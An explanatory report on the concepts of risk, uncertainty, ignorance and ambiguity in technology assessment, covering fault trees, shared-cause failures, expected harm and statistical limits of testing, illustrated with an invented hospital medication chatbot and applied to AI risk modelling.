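# Risk, uncertainty and ignorance in technology, and their use in assessing AI systems

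## Risk, uncertainty and ignorance: the three conditions

Risk, uncertainty and ignorance are three states of knowledge about the harm a technology may do. Under risk, an assessor knows what can go wrong and how likely it is. Under uncertainty, she knows what can go wrong but has no sound figure for the likelihood. Under ignorance, there may be harmful effects that she, and perhaps everyone else, has not thought of. The terms come from economics and decision theory. People who assess reactors, chemicals and medicines adopted them later, after public concern about new technologies in the late 1960s had made risk analysis a separate field. The terms are also relevant to machine learning systems (programs that acquire their behaviour from data rather than from rules a programmer has written), because the failures of these systems are often hard to test for.

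The three conditions differ in whether anyone has identified a harmful effect and whether anyone can give a reliable probability for it. If both are true, the condition is *risk*. If someone has identified the effect but nobody can give a reliable probability for it, the condition is *uncertainty*. If there are harmful effects that nobody has identified, the condition is *ignorance*, and nobody can begin to estimate probabilities for those effects.

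These answers can differ between effects of the same technology, so its assessors can face all three conditions at once. In an invented example, a hospital gives discharged patients a chat assistant built on a large language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to write replies). The assistant answers questions about medication, such as whether to take a tablet with food, what to do about a missed dose, and whether two medicines can be taken together. It draws on the hospital's leaflets and can pass questions to a pharmacist. Patients send it about 2,000 routine questions a day and a smaller number of unusual ones, and nobody reads most of the answers before the patient does.

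The hospital has drawn up a list of possible harms. One is a wrong dose in reply to a routine question. During a trial, pharmacists checked 10,000 such replies and found 30 wrong doses, or 3 in 1,000. The hospital can treat this as a risk as long as patients keep asking the same kinds of questions. Another entry concerns a patient who takes a herbal remedy, does not mention it, and reads that a new prescription is safe. The pharmacists know what the combination can do to a person but not how often it will happen, because the trial recorded only what patients typed, and these patients leave the remedy out. The hospital therefore faces uncertainty about this harm. The list has no entry under ignorance, for a reason explained below.

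### Measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty

The older of the two dividing lines comes from the American economist Frank Knight, who was trying to explain why businesses make profits. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) argued that hazards with known odds cannot explain them. Some champagne bottles burst, and no producer can tell which ones will, but the proportion is nearly constant, so producers include the loss in their price, as they do wages and materials. People who own too few buildings for their fire losses to even out can buy insurance, which turns the possible loss into a fixed premium. Competition removes any profit from these hazards, so profit must come from hazards that nobody can turn into a fixed cost.

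Knight then distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. The first is calculation, which gives the odds for a perfect die without any need to throw it. The second is counting, which is needed for events such as building fires, because people can't calculate from general principles how many buildings will burn in a year. The third is estimation. A manufacturer who is thinking of enlarging his factory judges how the expansion will turn out, and often how far to trust that judgement, which he may express as a fraction. But he can't check the fraction, because no set of factory extensions is similar enough to his own. Knight thought it "meaningless and fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that such a judgement is right. He used "risk" for what people can measure by calculating or counting, and "uncertainty" for the rest.

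On Knight's account, whether odds can be measured depends on whether one can form a group of similar cases. Knight did not claim that the line was sharp, since no two buildings are quite alike and hardly any decision is without some precedent. He also conceded that the difference matters little in practice to someone who faces a single case and treats it in isolation. It matters when cases add up. The hospital can expect about six wrong doses a day among its 2,000 routine questions, and can staff a telephone line accordingly. Cases involving hidden herbal remedies will also add up, but the hospital cannot estimate their total.

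Knight said little about effects that nobody has thought of. He included, "for completeness", a factor for occurrences too revolutionary and unexpected to count as errors of judgement. Later readers disagree about whether his "uncertainty" includes such effects. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Ignorance in Engineering Systems Design* (Oehmen and Kwakkel, 2022) takes the term to cover any choice in which either the consequences or their probabilities are unknown. Knight's book gives this reading some support, because the case he treats as posing no difficulty requires that all the alternatives be known and that each have an ascertainable probability. However, most of his examples are of people who know what might happen but cannot say how likely it is.

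Decision theorists later made the list of outcomes an explicit part of the definition. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa did so in a textbook of 1957, in a passage quoted by the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*. They distinguished three cases:

- *Certainty*: each action leads to one specific outcome.
- *Risk*: each action leads to one of a set of specific outcomes, and the decision-maker knows the probability of each. Their example is a bet on a fair coin that pays $10 for heads and costs $5 for tails.
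- *Uncertainty*: there is again a set of specific outcomes, but their probabilities are "completely unknown or are not even meaningful".

In all three cases the decision-maker starts with a complete set of possible outcomes. The scheme does not cover outcomes missing from that set, so technology assessment needs a further condition.

The scheme is also stricter at both ends than practice allows. Between a known probability and a completely unknown one lies a good deal of partial knowledge, such as a forecast that the chance of rain is between 0.1 and 0.4. Decision theorists now usually count such probability intervals as uncertainty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). At the other end, almost nobody knows a probability exactly outside textbook examples with dice and coins. To treat a decision as one under risk is therefore to choose a simplification, and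 the choice can be a good or a bad one. It is a good one for the failure rate of a component with a long and well-documented record. It is much weaker for an expert's guess about a new type of component. Hence "reliable" in the definition of risk, where Luce and Raiffa have "known". (Some theorists deny that anyone ever lacks a probability, because they take probabilities to be degrees of belief.)

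### Five senses of "risk"

Outside decision theory the word "risk" does several other jobs. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, separated five technical senses and illustrated them all with smoking:

1. An unwanted event that may or may not occur. Lung cancer is a risk that smokers run.
2. The cause of such an event. Smoking is a major health risk.
3. The probability of such an event. The risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life may be as high as 50%.
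4. The statistical expectation value of unwanted events, which is the standard sense in professional risk analysis. The total risk from smoking exceeds that from any other cause that risk analysts have studied.
5. The fact that someone decides with known probabilities. The odds of smoking-related disease are so well known that choosing whether to smoke is a "decision under risk".

From here on, this report uses "risk" as a quantity to mean the probability of an unwanted event (the third sense), and "risk" as a condition to mean the state of an assessor who has such a probability and can rely on it. It calls the fourth sense "expected harm", which is the probability of each listed effect multiplied by its severity, summed over all the listed effects.

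Risk in the third sense is a probability, and a probability always refers to a specified event or type of event. Hansson points out that someone who knows the probability of a power failure does not necessarily know what else can go wrong with the electrical system, which may also start fires or give people shocks. Similarly, the hospital's 3 in 1,000 is the probability of a wrong dose in a routine reply. It does not measure how dangerous the assistant is overall, though readers may assume it does if it appears alone on the first page of an assessment.

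### The casino and the jungle

Hansson's best-known illustration compares a gambler with an explorer. The gambler plays at a fair roulette wheel, where all the possible results are marked and anyone can work out the odds. The explorer is about to enter a part of the jungle where no human has been before. She knows that it has tigers and poisonous snakes, but she could only guess at the probability of an attack. She also has good reason to expect undescribed species, from microorganisms to large animals, some of which may be dangerous.

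*From the casino to the jungle* (Hansson, 2009) describes roulette as about as close as real life comes to a decision with known probabilities. Most decisions about new technologies are more like a jungle expedition, where the probabilities are unknown. Yet risk analysts tend to proceed as if they were at the roulette table, a habit Hansson calls the "tuxedo syndrome". He warns that this creates an illusion of control: analysts and the people they advise may believe they know what the risks are and how large they are, when they do not.

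The contrast between the wheel and the jungle is a little too stark to describe technology assessment in general. Much of what assessors deal with, including the hospital's wrong doses, is more like Knight's fire insurance, where nobody can calculate the odds from first principles but somebody has counted past cases. The comparison is most useful for showing that the jungle holds two kinds of danger, known ones such as tigers and ones that nobody has described. Hansson calls both "uncertainty", and notes that Luce and Raiffa's definition left out unknown dangers but later writers widened the term to include them. The two are worth separating because they allow different preparations. The explorer can ask about tigers, look for tracks and carry a rifle, but she can prepare for an animal that nobody has described only in general ways, such as going in slowly and keeping a way out.

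### Why examples of ignorance come from the past

Anyone who asks for an example of ignorance will get one that has expired. To name a harmful effect is to put it on the list, and from then on the question is how likely it is. So the examples in the literature carry dates. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a volume of historical case studies from 2001, sorts them like this:

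- *Risk*: asbestos as a cause of respiratory disease, lung cancer and mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs), from 1965.
- *Uncertainty*: antibiotics in animal feed and resistance to those antibiotics in people, from 1969.
- *Ignorance*: damage to the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, before 1974, and mesothelioma from asbestos before 1959.

Asbestos appears twice because the fibre stayed the same while knowledge of it changed.

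CFCs show how complete the ignorance can be. They were fairly inert under ordinary conditions and, by conventional measures, less hazardous than the substances they replaced. According to *Twelve late lessons*, a chapter of the same European Environment Agency volume, people had no idea that an ozone hole was possible, let alone how likely it was, until chemists proposed a mechanism in 1974. The chapter also gives a medical case, diethylstilboestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that doctors gave to women and that turned out to affect their children. An assessor could have recorded every reaction in the women and still have missed the harm to the children.

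The hospital's missing entry is of this kind. Suppose that a year after launch, a district nurse notices that patients tape printouts of the assistant's answers inside the medicine cupboard and keep following them after a doctor has changed the prescription. Nobody had thought of this when the hospital wrote its list. Checking replies for wrong doses would not have revealed the problem, because each answer was correct on the day the assistant gave it. Now that someone has described the problem, the next hospital can list it as an uncertainty, and perhaps later as a risk if someone measures how often it happens.

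An effect counts as listed only when its description is specific enough for someone to watch for it, test for it or guard against it. The hospital could not have covered itself from the start with an entry reading "a patient comes to harm in some way we have not foreseen", because that applies to nearly everything and gives nobody anything to look for. Similarly, the explorer knows in general that unknown species may be dangerous, but she is still ignorant of what they are.

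The agency's editors distinguish "institutional ignorance", where the information exists somewhere in society but has not reached the people who decide, from "societal ignorance", where nobody has it. If another hospital has already found the taped-up answers, this hospital could have learned about them with a telephone call. If nobody has found them, it can find out only through research or by watching what patients do.

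### Stirling's matrix and the fourth cell

Andy Stirling, a researcher on science and technology policy at the University of Sussex, arranges the conditions in a two-by-two matrix in his 2010 *Nature* comment article *Keep it complex*. One axis is knowledge of possibilities, meaning what may happen, and the other is knowledge of probabilities. Each kind of knowledge is either unproblematic or problematic.

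| | Probabilities unproblematic | Probabilities problematic |
|---|---|---|
| **Possibilities unproblematic** | Risk | Uncertainty |
| **Possibilities problematic** | Ambiguity | Ignorance |

The new cell, ambiguity, is Stirling's term for disagreement among experts over how to frame the options, the outcomes, or what counts as a benefit or a harm. One adviser asks which option is safest, another whether the proposed option is tolerable, and a third whether it is worse than what people have now. Each may give a sound answer to a different question. Stirling cites work in rational choice theory to argue that there is no logical guarantee that analysis of such cases will lead to a single answer.

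Ambiguity can remain even when everyone agrees on the numbers. Suppose the hospital's trial shows beyond dispute that four in ten patients who use the assistant stop phoning the pharmacist. The finance director counts this as a saving, but the pharmacist counts it as a harm because she learns about patients' dizziness, money trouble and use of herbal remedies from those calls. A larger trial would give a more exact figure but would not resolve their disagreement.

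Ambiguity therefore fits a little awkwardly with risk, uncertainty and ignorance. Research can move an effect from ignorance to uncertainty and then to risk, but a dispute over what counts as harm may outlast any amount of research. Such a dispute can also arise when the probabilities are poorly known, which ambiguity's position in Stirling's table rather obscures. Oehmen and Kwakkel avoid both difficulties by putting disagreement on a separate axis. For each of risk, uncertainty and ignorance, they ask whether the people concerned share their core values. Their arrangement is probably tidier, but most readers will meet Stirling's. His main point, that an assessor may settle the probabilities without settling what they are probabilities of, holds in both.

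### The same words with other meanings

None of these terms is standard across fields. Oehmen and Kwakkel start from the definition of risk in ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. This definition requires neither a probability nor a complete list of effects, so it covers all three conditions. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) collected headings under which scholars discuss effects that nobody has listed, or closely related ideas, including "unforeseen contingencies" and "unawareness" in economics, "state space uncertainty" in philosophy and "Knightian uncertainty" in studies of entrepreneurship. The STEPS Centre's *Uncertainty and incomplete knowledge*, a unit of an online course built around Stirling's work, uses "incertitude" for all four cells of his matrix.

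| Word | Who uses it this way | What they mean | Term used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | ISO 31000 | The effect of uncertainty on objectives | Any of the three conditions |
| Risk | Professional risk analysts | Probability multiplied by severity | Expected harm |
| Uncertainty | Luce and Raiffa | Outcomes listed, probabilities unknown | Uncertainty |
| Uncertainty | Hansson | Unknown probabilities, and unknown dangers as well | Uncertainty and ignorance |
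| Ignorance | Some decision theorists | Outcomes listed, no information at all about probabilities | Uncertainty |
| Ambiguity | Many economists | Unknown probabilities | Uncertainty |
| Unawareness | Some economists | Outcomes that nobody has thought of | Ignorance |

Statisticians and machine learning researchers divide uncertainty differently, into aleatoric uncertainty (due to chance) and epistemic uncertainty (due to lack of knowledge).

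The conflicting uses of "ignorance" are the most likely to mislead. Decision theory textbooks offer rules for "decision under ignorance", such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The hospital could apply that rule to the harms on its list without knowing any probabilities. But the rule covers only outcomes that someone has written down, and the hospital's list did not include the taped-up answers in the medicine cupboard.

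## How a technological risk is calculated

An assessor can estimate the probability of a harmful effect by counting how often it has happened, which is how the hospital got its figure of 3 wrong doses in 1,000 replies. If the record is too short for that, she can work out which failures would have to occur together to produce the effect and combine their probabilities. This is usually how assessors get figures for accidents that have never happened.

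### Counting past failures

Hansson gives the example of car airbags. Engineers find out how often the airbag in a certain make of car fails to open by collecting statistics from collisions involving such cars. A model that is about to go on sale has no collision statistics yet. Engineers can use the failure rate from earlier models if the design has hardly changed, but not if they have altered it significantly.

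The hospital will face the same choice when its supplier replaces the language model inside the assistant. Nobody can compare the old and new models the way engineers compare the drawings of two airbags. As Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, developers fit a model's internal structure to data instead of designing it, so they have no blueprint of its logic. The hospital would therefore be wise to check another 10,000 replies from the new model.

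Counting also doesn't work when failures are rare. Hansson notes that most types of reactor in use have never had a serious accident, so there is nothing to count. A clean record is limited evidence of safety. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) came out, American power reactors of the usual types had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a core melting. If cores melted once in every 1,000 reactor-years on average, the chance of no core melting in that time would still have been about four in five.

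### Building a fault tree

The US Atomic Energy Commission started the study in 1972, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over as regulator in 1975, completed it. Until then, American regulators had based their rules on experience, test results and expert judgement, without systematically quantifying the probabilities, according to a statement by the regulator in a University of Idaho online textbook. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people for three years, at a cost of about $4 million. His team wrote that the risks "had to be estimated, rather than measured". They used a method now known as probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the probability of an accident by combining the probabilities of the events that lead to it.

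One of its main tools is the fault tree, a diagram with the accident at the top and its possible causes underneath. Where the accident requires several failures together, the analyst joins them with an AND. Where any one of them is enough, she joins them with an OR. Rasmussen's team described two broad situations in which a reactor core could melt. In one, the reactor loses its cooling water and the emergency cooling fails as well. In the other, something happens that requires the reactor to shut down (engineers call this a transient), and either the shutdown or the removal of the remaining heat fails. As a formula, with the bar read as "given that":

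P(melt) ≈ P(coolant lost) × P(emergency cooling fails | coolant lost) + P(transient) × P(shutdown or heat removal fails | transient)

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a reactor loses its coolant once in 1,000 years, and the emergency cooling fails on 1 in 100 of those occasions. The chance of the first situation is then 1 in 100,000 a year. Suppose also that there is one transient a year, and the shutdown or the heat removal fails in 1 in 50,000 transients. The chance of the second situation is then 1 in 50,000 a year, and the two together come to 3 in 100,000. An analyst can work this out without anyone having seen a core melt, by using records of pumps that did not start and valves that stuck, which power stations have plenty of.

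The same tree also shows the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the accident, which engineers call minimal cut sets. There are three here: lost coolant with failed emergency cooling, a transient with a failed shutdown, and a transient with failed heat removal. An extra safeguard is likely to do most good against these combinations, since they are the most direct routes to a melt. Analysts usually combine fault trees with event trees, which run forwards from one event, such as a burst pipe, and branch each time a safeguard either works or fails.

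Rasmussen's team estimated that, with 100 plants running, a person's chance of dying in a reactor accident was 1 in 5 billion a year. For comparison, they gave 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles and 1 in 2 million for lightning. They thought their probabilities might be wrong by a factor of about five either way, and their estimates of the number of deaths by a factor of about four. They left it to "a broader segment of society" to decide whether such a risk was acceptable.

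The figures soon lost support. After a review group reported in September 1978, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that its peer review had been inadequate. In 1979, equipment failures and human errors led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the accident restored the study's credibility, because Rasmussen's team had identified key weaknesses behind it. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history the Commission published under the study's report number, presents the study as the introduction of risk assessment to reactor regulation. But the accident confirmed the team's account of how reactors fail much more than it confirmed their numbers, because one accident can show that a path to a meltdown is real but not that the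 estimate of 1 in 5 billion was right.

### When failures share a cause

In the formula above, the probability that the emergency cooling fails is the probability *given that* the coolant is lost. If a burst pipe also damages the emergency pumps, that probability is much higher than the pumps' ordinary failure rate. Analysts who overlook such connections can get the answer badly wrong, as one of Hansson's examples shows.

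Suppose an accident will happen if two safety valves both fail, and experience shows that each has a 1 in 500 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the probability of both failing in the same year is 1/500 × 1/500, or 1 in 250,000. (Hansson's paper has 1/25000, a misprint.) But the failures may not be independent, because one careless maintenance crew may have serviced both valves, or a fault elsewhere may overheat them both.

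Suppose that a tenth of each valve's failures have a cause that disables both. The probability of this shared cause occurring is 1/10 × 1/500, or 1 in 5,000 a year. The two valves can still fail separately in the same year, but that adds only about 1 in 300,000. The probability of losing both is therefore about 1 in 5,000, some 50 times higher than in the first calculation. The second valve makes the accident about ten times less likely, not 500 times as first calculated.

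Adding more valves hardly helps if a single event can disable them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 probability of failure. If they failed independently, the chance of losing all three would be one in a billion, but it is higher because a single fire could destroy them all. If a tenth of each valve's failures come from causes that disable all three, the chance is about 1 in 10,000. This result depends almost entirely on the figure of one tenth, which is harder to establish than the failure rate of a single valve because engineers have fewer joint failures to study.

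AI developers and their customers often stack safeguards in the same way. Suppose the hospital adds two automatic checkers to its assistant. One compares each reply with the hospital's leaflets, and the other looks for doses outside the normal range. The supplier built both on the same base model, a general language model that developers adapt for particular jobs. In tests, each checker misses 1 wrong dose in 20. The assistant writes about six wrong doses a day, or 2,190 a year. If the checkers miss wrong doses independently, both will miss 1 in 400, and five or six wrong doses a year will reach patients. If half of each checker's misses come from a shared cause and the rest are independent, both will miss about 1 in 39, and about 56 a year will reach patients.

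Half is a guess, but there is reason to expect a good deal of overlap, because both checkers learned from the same text. If that text gave the base model a wrong maximum dose for some drug, or a tendency to misread an abbreviation, both may have inherited the fault. The hospital can measure the overlap by planting, say, 1,000 wrong doses and counting those that get past both checkers. It should expect two or three if the misses are independent and about 26 if half are shared. The assistant may run on the same base model too. In that case the checkers may be especially poor at spotting the assistant's own mistakes, and a test that uses mistakes invented by pharmacists would overstate how well the checkers work.

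### Expected harm and its critics

A probability is only part of what a decision-maker needs. In 1981 Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, whose definition Touzet and colleagues adopt for AI, described risk as a triplet: a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. An assessment is then a list of triplets, one for each scenario. Expected harm reduces the list to a single number. Hansson gives an operation with two possible accidents:

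| Scenario | Likelihood | Consequence | Likelihood × consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type of accident | 1% | 5 deaths | 0.05 deaths |
| Second type of accident | 2% | 1 death | 0.02 deaths |
| **Both** | | | **0.07 deaths** |

The result is an average: 100 such operations would lead to about seven deaths. People have calculated averages like this since the 17th century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the Reactor Safety Study introduced the word "risk" for them into risk analysis. The study's executive summary, though, mostly keeps likelihood and consequence apart. It gives separate figures for a person's yearly chance of being injured in a car accident (about 1 in 130) and of being killed in one (about 1 in 4,000), and it plots reactor accidents as curves showing how often an accident might kill a given number of people.

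Later writers were less careful. Hansson quotes one from 1985 on a meltdown that would kill 50,000 people and has a probability of 1 in 100 million per reactor-year. The writer says it contributes "only about two per cent" of the average health effects of reactor accidents. Multiplying the deaths by the probability gives 0.0005 expected deaths per reactor-year, but many people would object to dismissing 50,000 deaths in this way.

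Hansson makes the objection more precise by comparing two risks with the same expected harm of one death: a 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people die, and a 1 in 10 chance that ten people die. There can be moral reasons to regard one as worse, and people who favour precaution would give priority to preventing the large, improbable accident. An assessor can meet this objection by keeping the triplets and reporting the large accident separately, as Rasmussen did in his curves. Banks similarly calculate the average loss on their worst days (the worst 5%, for example) as well as the usual range of losses.

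In some industries, engineers must also meet requirements that ignore probability. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an airliner, which must be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. The US Navy's submarine safety programme does not use probabilistic assessments for certification at all because, in its view, nobody can verify them. It accepts only evidence from observations, measurements and tests.

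Another criticism of expected harm is that it doesn't account for who gets hurt. Hansson writes that most people care whether someone seeking a fortune endangers himself or somebody else. The hospital's assistant might save the hospital money while most of the wrong doses went to patients who read English poorly. The hospital can and should calculate expected harm separately for these patients, but this will only show how unequal the arrangement is. Somebody still has to decide whether it is fair. Hansson accepts that two dangers with the same expected harm are arguably equal in size, but argues that they may not be equally acceptable.

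Even with better bookkeeping, nobody can list every way in which a complex system may fail. Hansson therefore concludes that fault trees cannot give the total risk of a technology. A sum that omits some possible failures is too low by an unknown amount, even if every probability in it is correct. He still thinks fault trees are worth drawing because they find weaknesses efficiently, and Three Mile Island supports this view. In 2005 he reported growing scepticism about calculating accident probabilities in this way, but the nuclear industry has kept the method. Touzet and colleagues describe three levels of analysis in current use, which estimate how often the core will suffer damage, how likely the containment is to fail and release radioactivity, and how this would affect people and the environment outside. Regulators also require proof that a plant can survive a fixed set of severe accidents,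 so they do not depend on the calculated total alone.

### Adapting probabilistic risk assessment to AI

A fault tree needs parts with failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares a power grid with a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI systems. An engineer can divide the grid into generators, lines, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network in this way. The network's behaviour may also change whenever the developer retrains it, and it may fail in ways that its designers did not foresee.

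Wisakanto and colleagues first sort possible harms by whether assessors are aware of them and whether they understand them:

| | **Aware of the harm** | **Not aware of the harm** |
|---|---|---|
| **Understand it** | *Known knowns*, such as a well-documented way in which a system exploits the rule that rewards it. Assessors can measure these. | *Unknown knowns*, such as a gap in testing that experts could explain but nobody has noticed. Assessors can review their assumptions and monitor the system in use. |
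| **Do not understand it** | *Known unknowns*, such as a jump in capability that people expect but cannot describe in detail. Assessors can model scenarios. | *Unknown unknowns*, such as behaviour that nobody has foreseen. Assessors can explore, reassess often and leave a margin. |

The left column roughly covers risk and uncertainty, and the right column covers ignorance. The match isn't exact, because people can understand a harm without having a probability for it. The danger from herbal remedies, for instance, is a known known because the hospital's pharmacists understand it, but it is still an uncertainty. Unknown knowns resemble the European Environment Agency's "institutional ignorance", where the knowledge exists but hasn't reached the people who decide.

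The assessment then goes through the following steps, which the researchers have built into a spreadsheet:

1. The assessor picks an aspect of the system: something it can do, a field it knows about, a means of acting on the world (such as internet access), or a part of society it could affect.
2. She asks what harm would become possible if this aspect were as strong as it plausibly could be while the others stayed the same. She considers harm from the system doing something too well as well as harm from its mistakes, and writes out a chain of events for each scenario.
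3. She rates the severity of the outcome from 1 (marginal) to 6 (a global catastrophe).
4. She rates the likelihood from 8 (odds between 1 in 1 and 1 in 10) down to 0 (beyond 1 in a trillion), by estimating the probability of each event in the chain.
5. A table converts each pair of ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9, and a report card gives the highest level found for each group of aspects.

For the fourth step Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified formula:

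P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

With invented values of 1/2, 1/10 and 1/50, the result is 1 in 1,000. Each factor is conditional on the one before, so the formula, unlike the first calculation for the valves, does not assume independence. But the assessor has to know these conditional probabilities. If she can only narrow each one to a range whose highest value is ten times its lowest, the highest value for the product will be 1,000 times the lowest. This is one reason to use broad bands, which Wisakanto and colleagues prefer to exact figures for unprecedented events.

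The report card shows the highest risk level in each group, not the expected harm, so ten scenarios at level 6 look the same as one, although a separate table counts the scenarios. When team members disagree, they compare their reasoning and keep the highest remaining estimate. Both rules make it less likely that averaging will hide a serious danger, but they also make the results hard to compare with figures from other industries. When the paper came out, the spreadsheet was an early version in its first user tests.

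Touzet and colleagues go further in trying to quantify risk. They complain that AI developers mostly measure what their systems can do and treat the score as the risk. In their view, the score is only an input to a risk estimate, which also requires setting out the steps from the system to the harm and estimating how likely each one is. One of their event trees starts with a company releasing a model that can write very convincing phishing messages (messages that trick people into giving away passwords). The branches depend on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method and, if they don't, whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure such as the power grid.

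There is hardly any record of failures to draw on for such questions, so Touzet and colleagues recommend structured ways of asking experts. In the Delphi method, a panel gives anonymous estimates as ranges, sees a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and revises its estimates over several rounds. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value from every range, calculates the outcome, and repeats this thousands of times to show how widely the outcome could vary.

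The problem of the two valves also arises here, and Touzet and colleagues suggest two tools for it. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which events influence which, with conditional probabilities for the connections. A copula is a function that describes how strongly two quantities vary together, without specifying why. Both let an analyst account for shared causes, but she has to estimate separately how common those causes are. Attackers create another kind of dependence because they learn from failed attempts. If 100 phishing attempts fail, the next one will probably be better, so an analyst who treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the danger.

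### Models that put numbers on AI misuse

Several researchers have produced numerical estimates of risk. Righetti (2025), cited by Touzet and colleagues, used historical studies, expert judgement and forecasting to turn test results into estimates of the likelihood and damage of bioterrorism. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents a more detailed example, with nine models of computer crime. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the general method.

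Each model covers one type of attack, such as ransomware, where criminals lock a victim's files and demand money. The result is an expected harm in money:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attacks per attacker per year × probability that an attack succeeds × damage per successful attack

Murray and colleagues estimate this first for attackers who make little or no use of AI, and then for attackers with AI systems of a given ability. The difference between the two estimates is the "uplift" from AI. Since the four factors are multiplied together, the damage would be about five times as large if AI raised each of them by half.

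The inputs differ a good deal in quality:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Ability of AI systems | Scores on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench |
| The four factors without AI | Threat data and past cases where available, with one expert reviewing each model |
| Effect of AI on the factors in one model | The judgement of nine cybersecurity experts, in two rounds with a discussion in between |
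| Effect of AI across the set of models | Language models playing the part of experts, with one human expert looking for implausible values |

Only the scores are fully measured. The figures without AI are partly measured. The whole estimate of uplift depends on the link between a score and the behaviour of real criminals, which is a matter of opinion. The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities of success. They also disagreed more as the tasks became harder.

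The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts but often gave lower figures for quantities, and they expressed less uncertainty, especially about very capable systems. Their lower uncertainty is not a sign of greater knowledge. Simulated experts that run on the same language model may share its errors, just as the hospital's two checkers may share theirs. If they do, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who trained in different places.

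In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of 2025 raised the expected damage. The estimates were much higher still for a system that could reliably do every task in the two sets. The models showed no general pattern in whether AI helped unskilled or skilled attackers more. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They published the numbers so that experts who disagree can point to the figure they think is wrong.

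These models are, in principle, easier to check than the Reactor Safety Study. Core melts were too rare to test Rasmussen's estimates, but computer crime happens every day, so researchers could compare predicted and actual damage each year. In practice, the data are incomplete because many companies keep quiet about break-ins and criminals do not report failed attempts.

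## What tests can show about the likelihood of an AI failure

The hospital could estimate its rate of wrong doses because its pharmacists found 30 of them. A rarer and more serious mistake may not turn up in a test. Suppose patients ask the assistant 200,000 times a year whether it is safe to take two medicines together, and the pharmacists worry most that it will approve a dangerous combination. They check 10,000 of its answers to these questions and find no such mistake. The true rate is probably not zero, but a short calculation gives the highest rate that is reasonably consistent with finding none.

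### What a clean result rules out

Call the probability of a harmful answer *p* and the number of independent tests *n*. One test comes out clean with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them do with probability (1 − *p*)^n. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, the limit is the value of *p* at which the chance of a clean run falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

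The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 10,000 tests, the limit is 3 in 10,000. At 200,000 questions a year, that rate would produce 60 harmful answers.

The hospital should not expect 60, because that is an upper limit and the true figure may be far lower. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3 in 10,000, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. To say that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 3 in 10,000, the pharmacists would also have to judge which rates were plausible before the test.

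The same formula gives the number of tests needed for a given limit. For the hospital to expect no more than one harmful answer a year, *p* must be 1 in 200,000 and *n* must be 600,000, which is three years' worth of questions. In general, to show that no more than one failure should be expected over a period of use, an assessor must test three times as many cases as that period will include, without a failure. A single failure in the test raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, or 95 harmful answers a year for the hospital's original test.

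### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers had trouble testing for very rare failures long before language models. Requirements for life-critical software can be as strict as one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates the average wait to see such software fail once. The wait is about 1.1 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at the same time. To show with 95% confidence that the software meets the requirement, testers would have to run it for three times as long without a failure.

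The requirement of no more than one failure in a billion hours is less extreme than it looks. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a system with this failure rate would still have about a one in ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

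Testers can repair faults as they find them, but the returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, the testing after 40 failures had lasted 22 times as long as the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it had lasted 70 times as long. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and testers need another long run without failures before they can have much confidence that it hasn't.

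These limits are most severe for software that runs continuously. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day could meet the same requirement after about 16 months of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. The hospital can test more easily than an aircraft manufacturer because a computer can send the assistant questions much faster than patients do. But pharmacists would have to check whether each answer is right, and at one minute per answer, checking 600,000 answers would take 10,000 hours.

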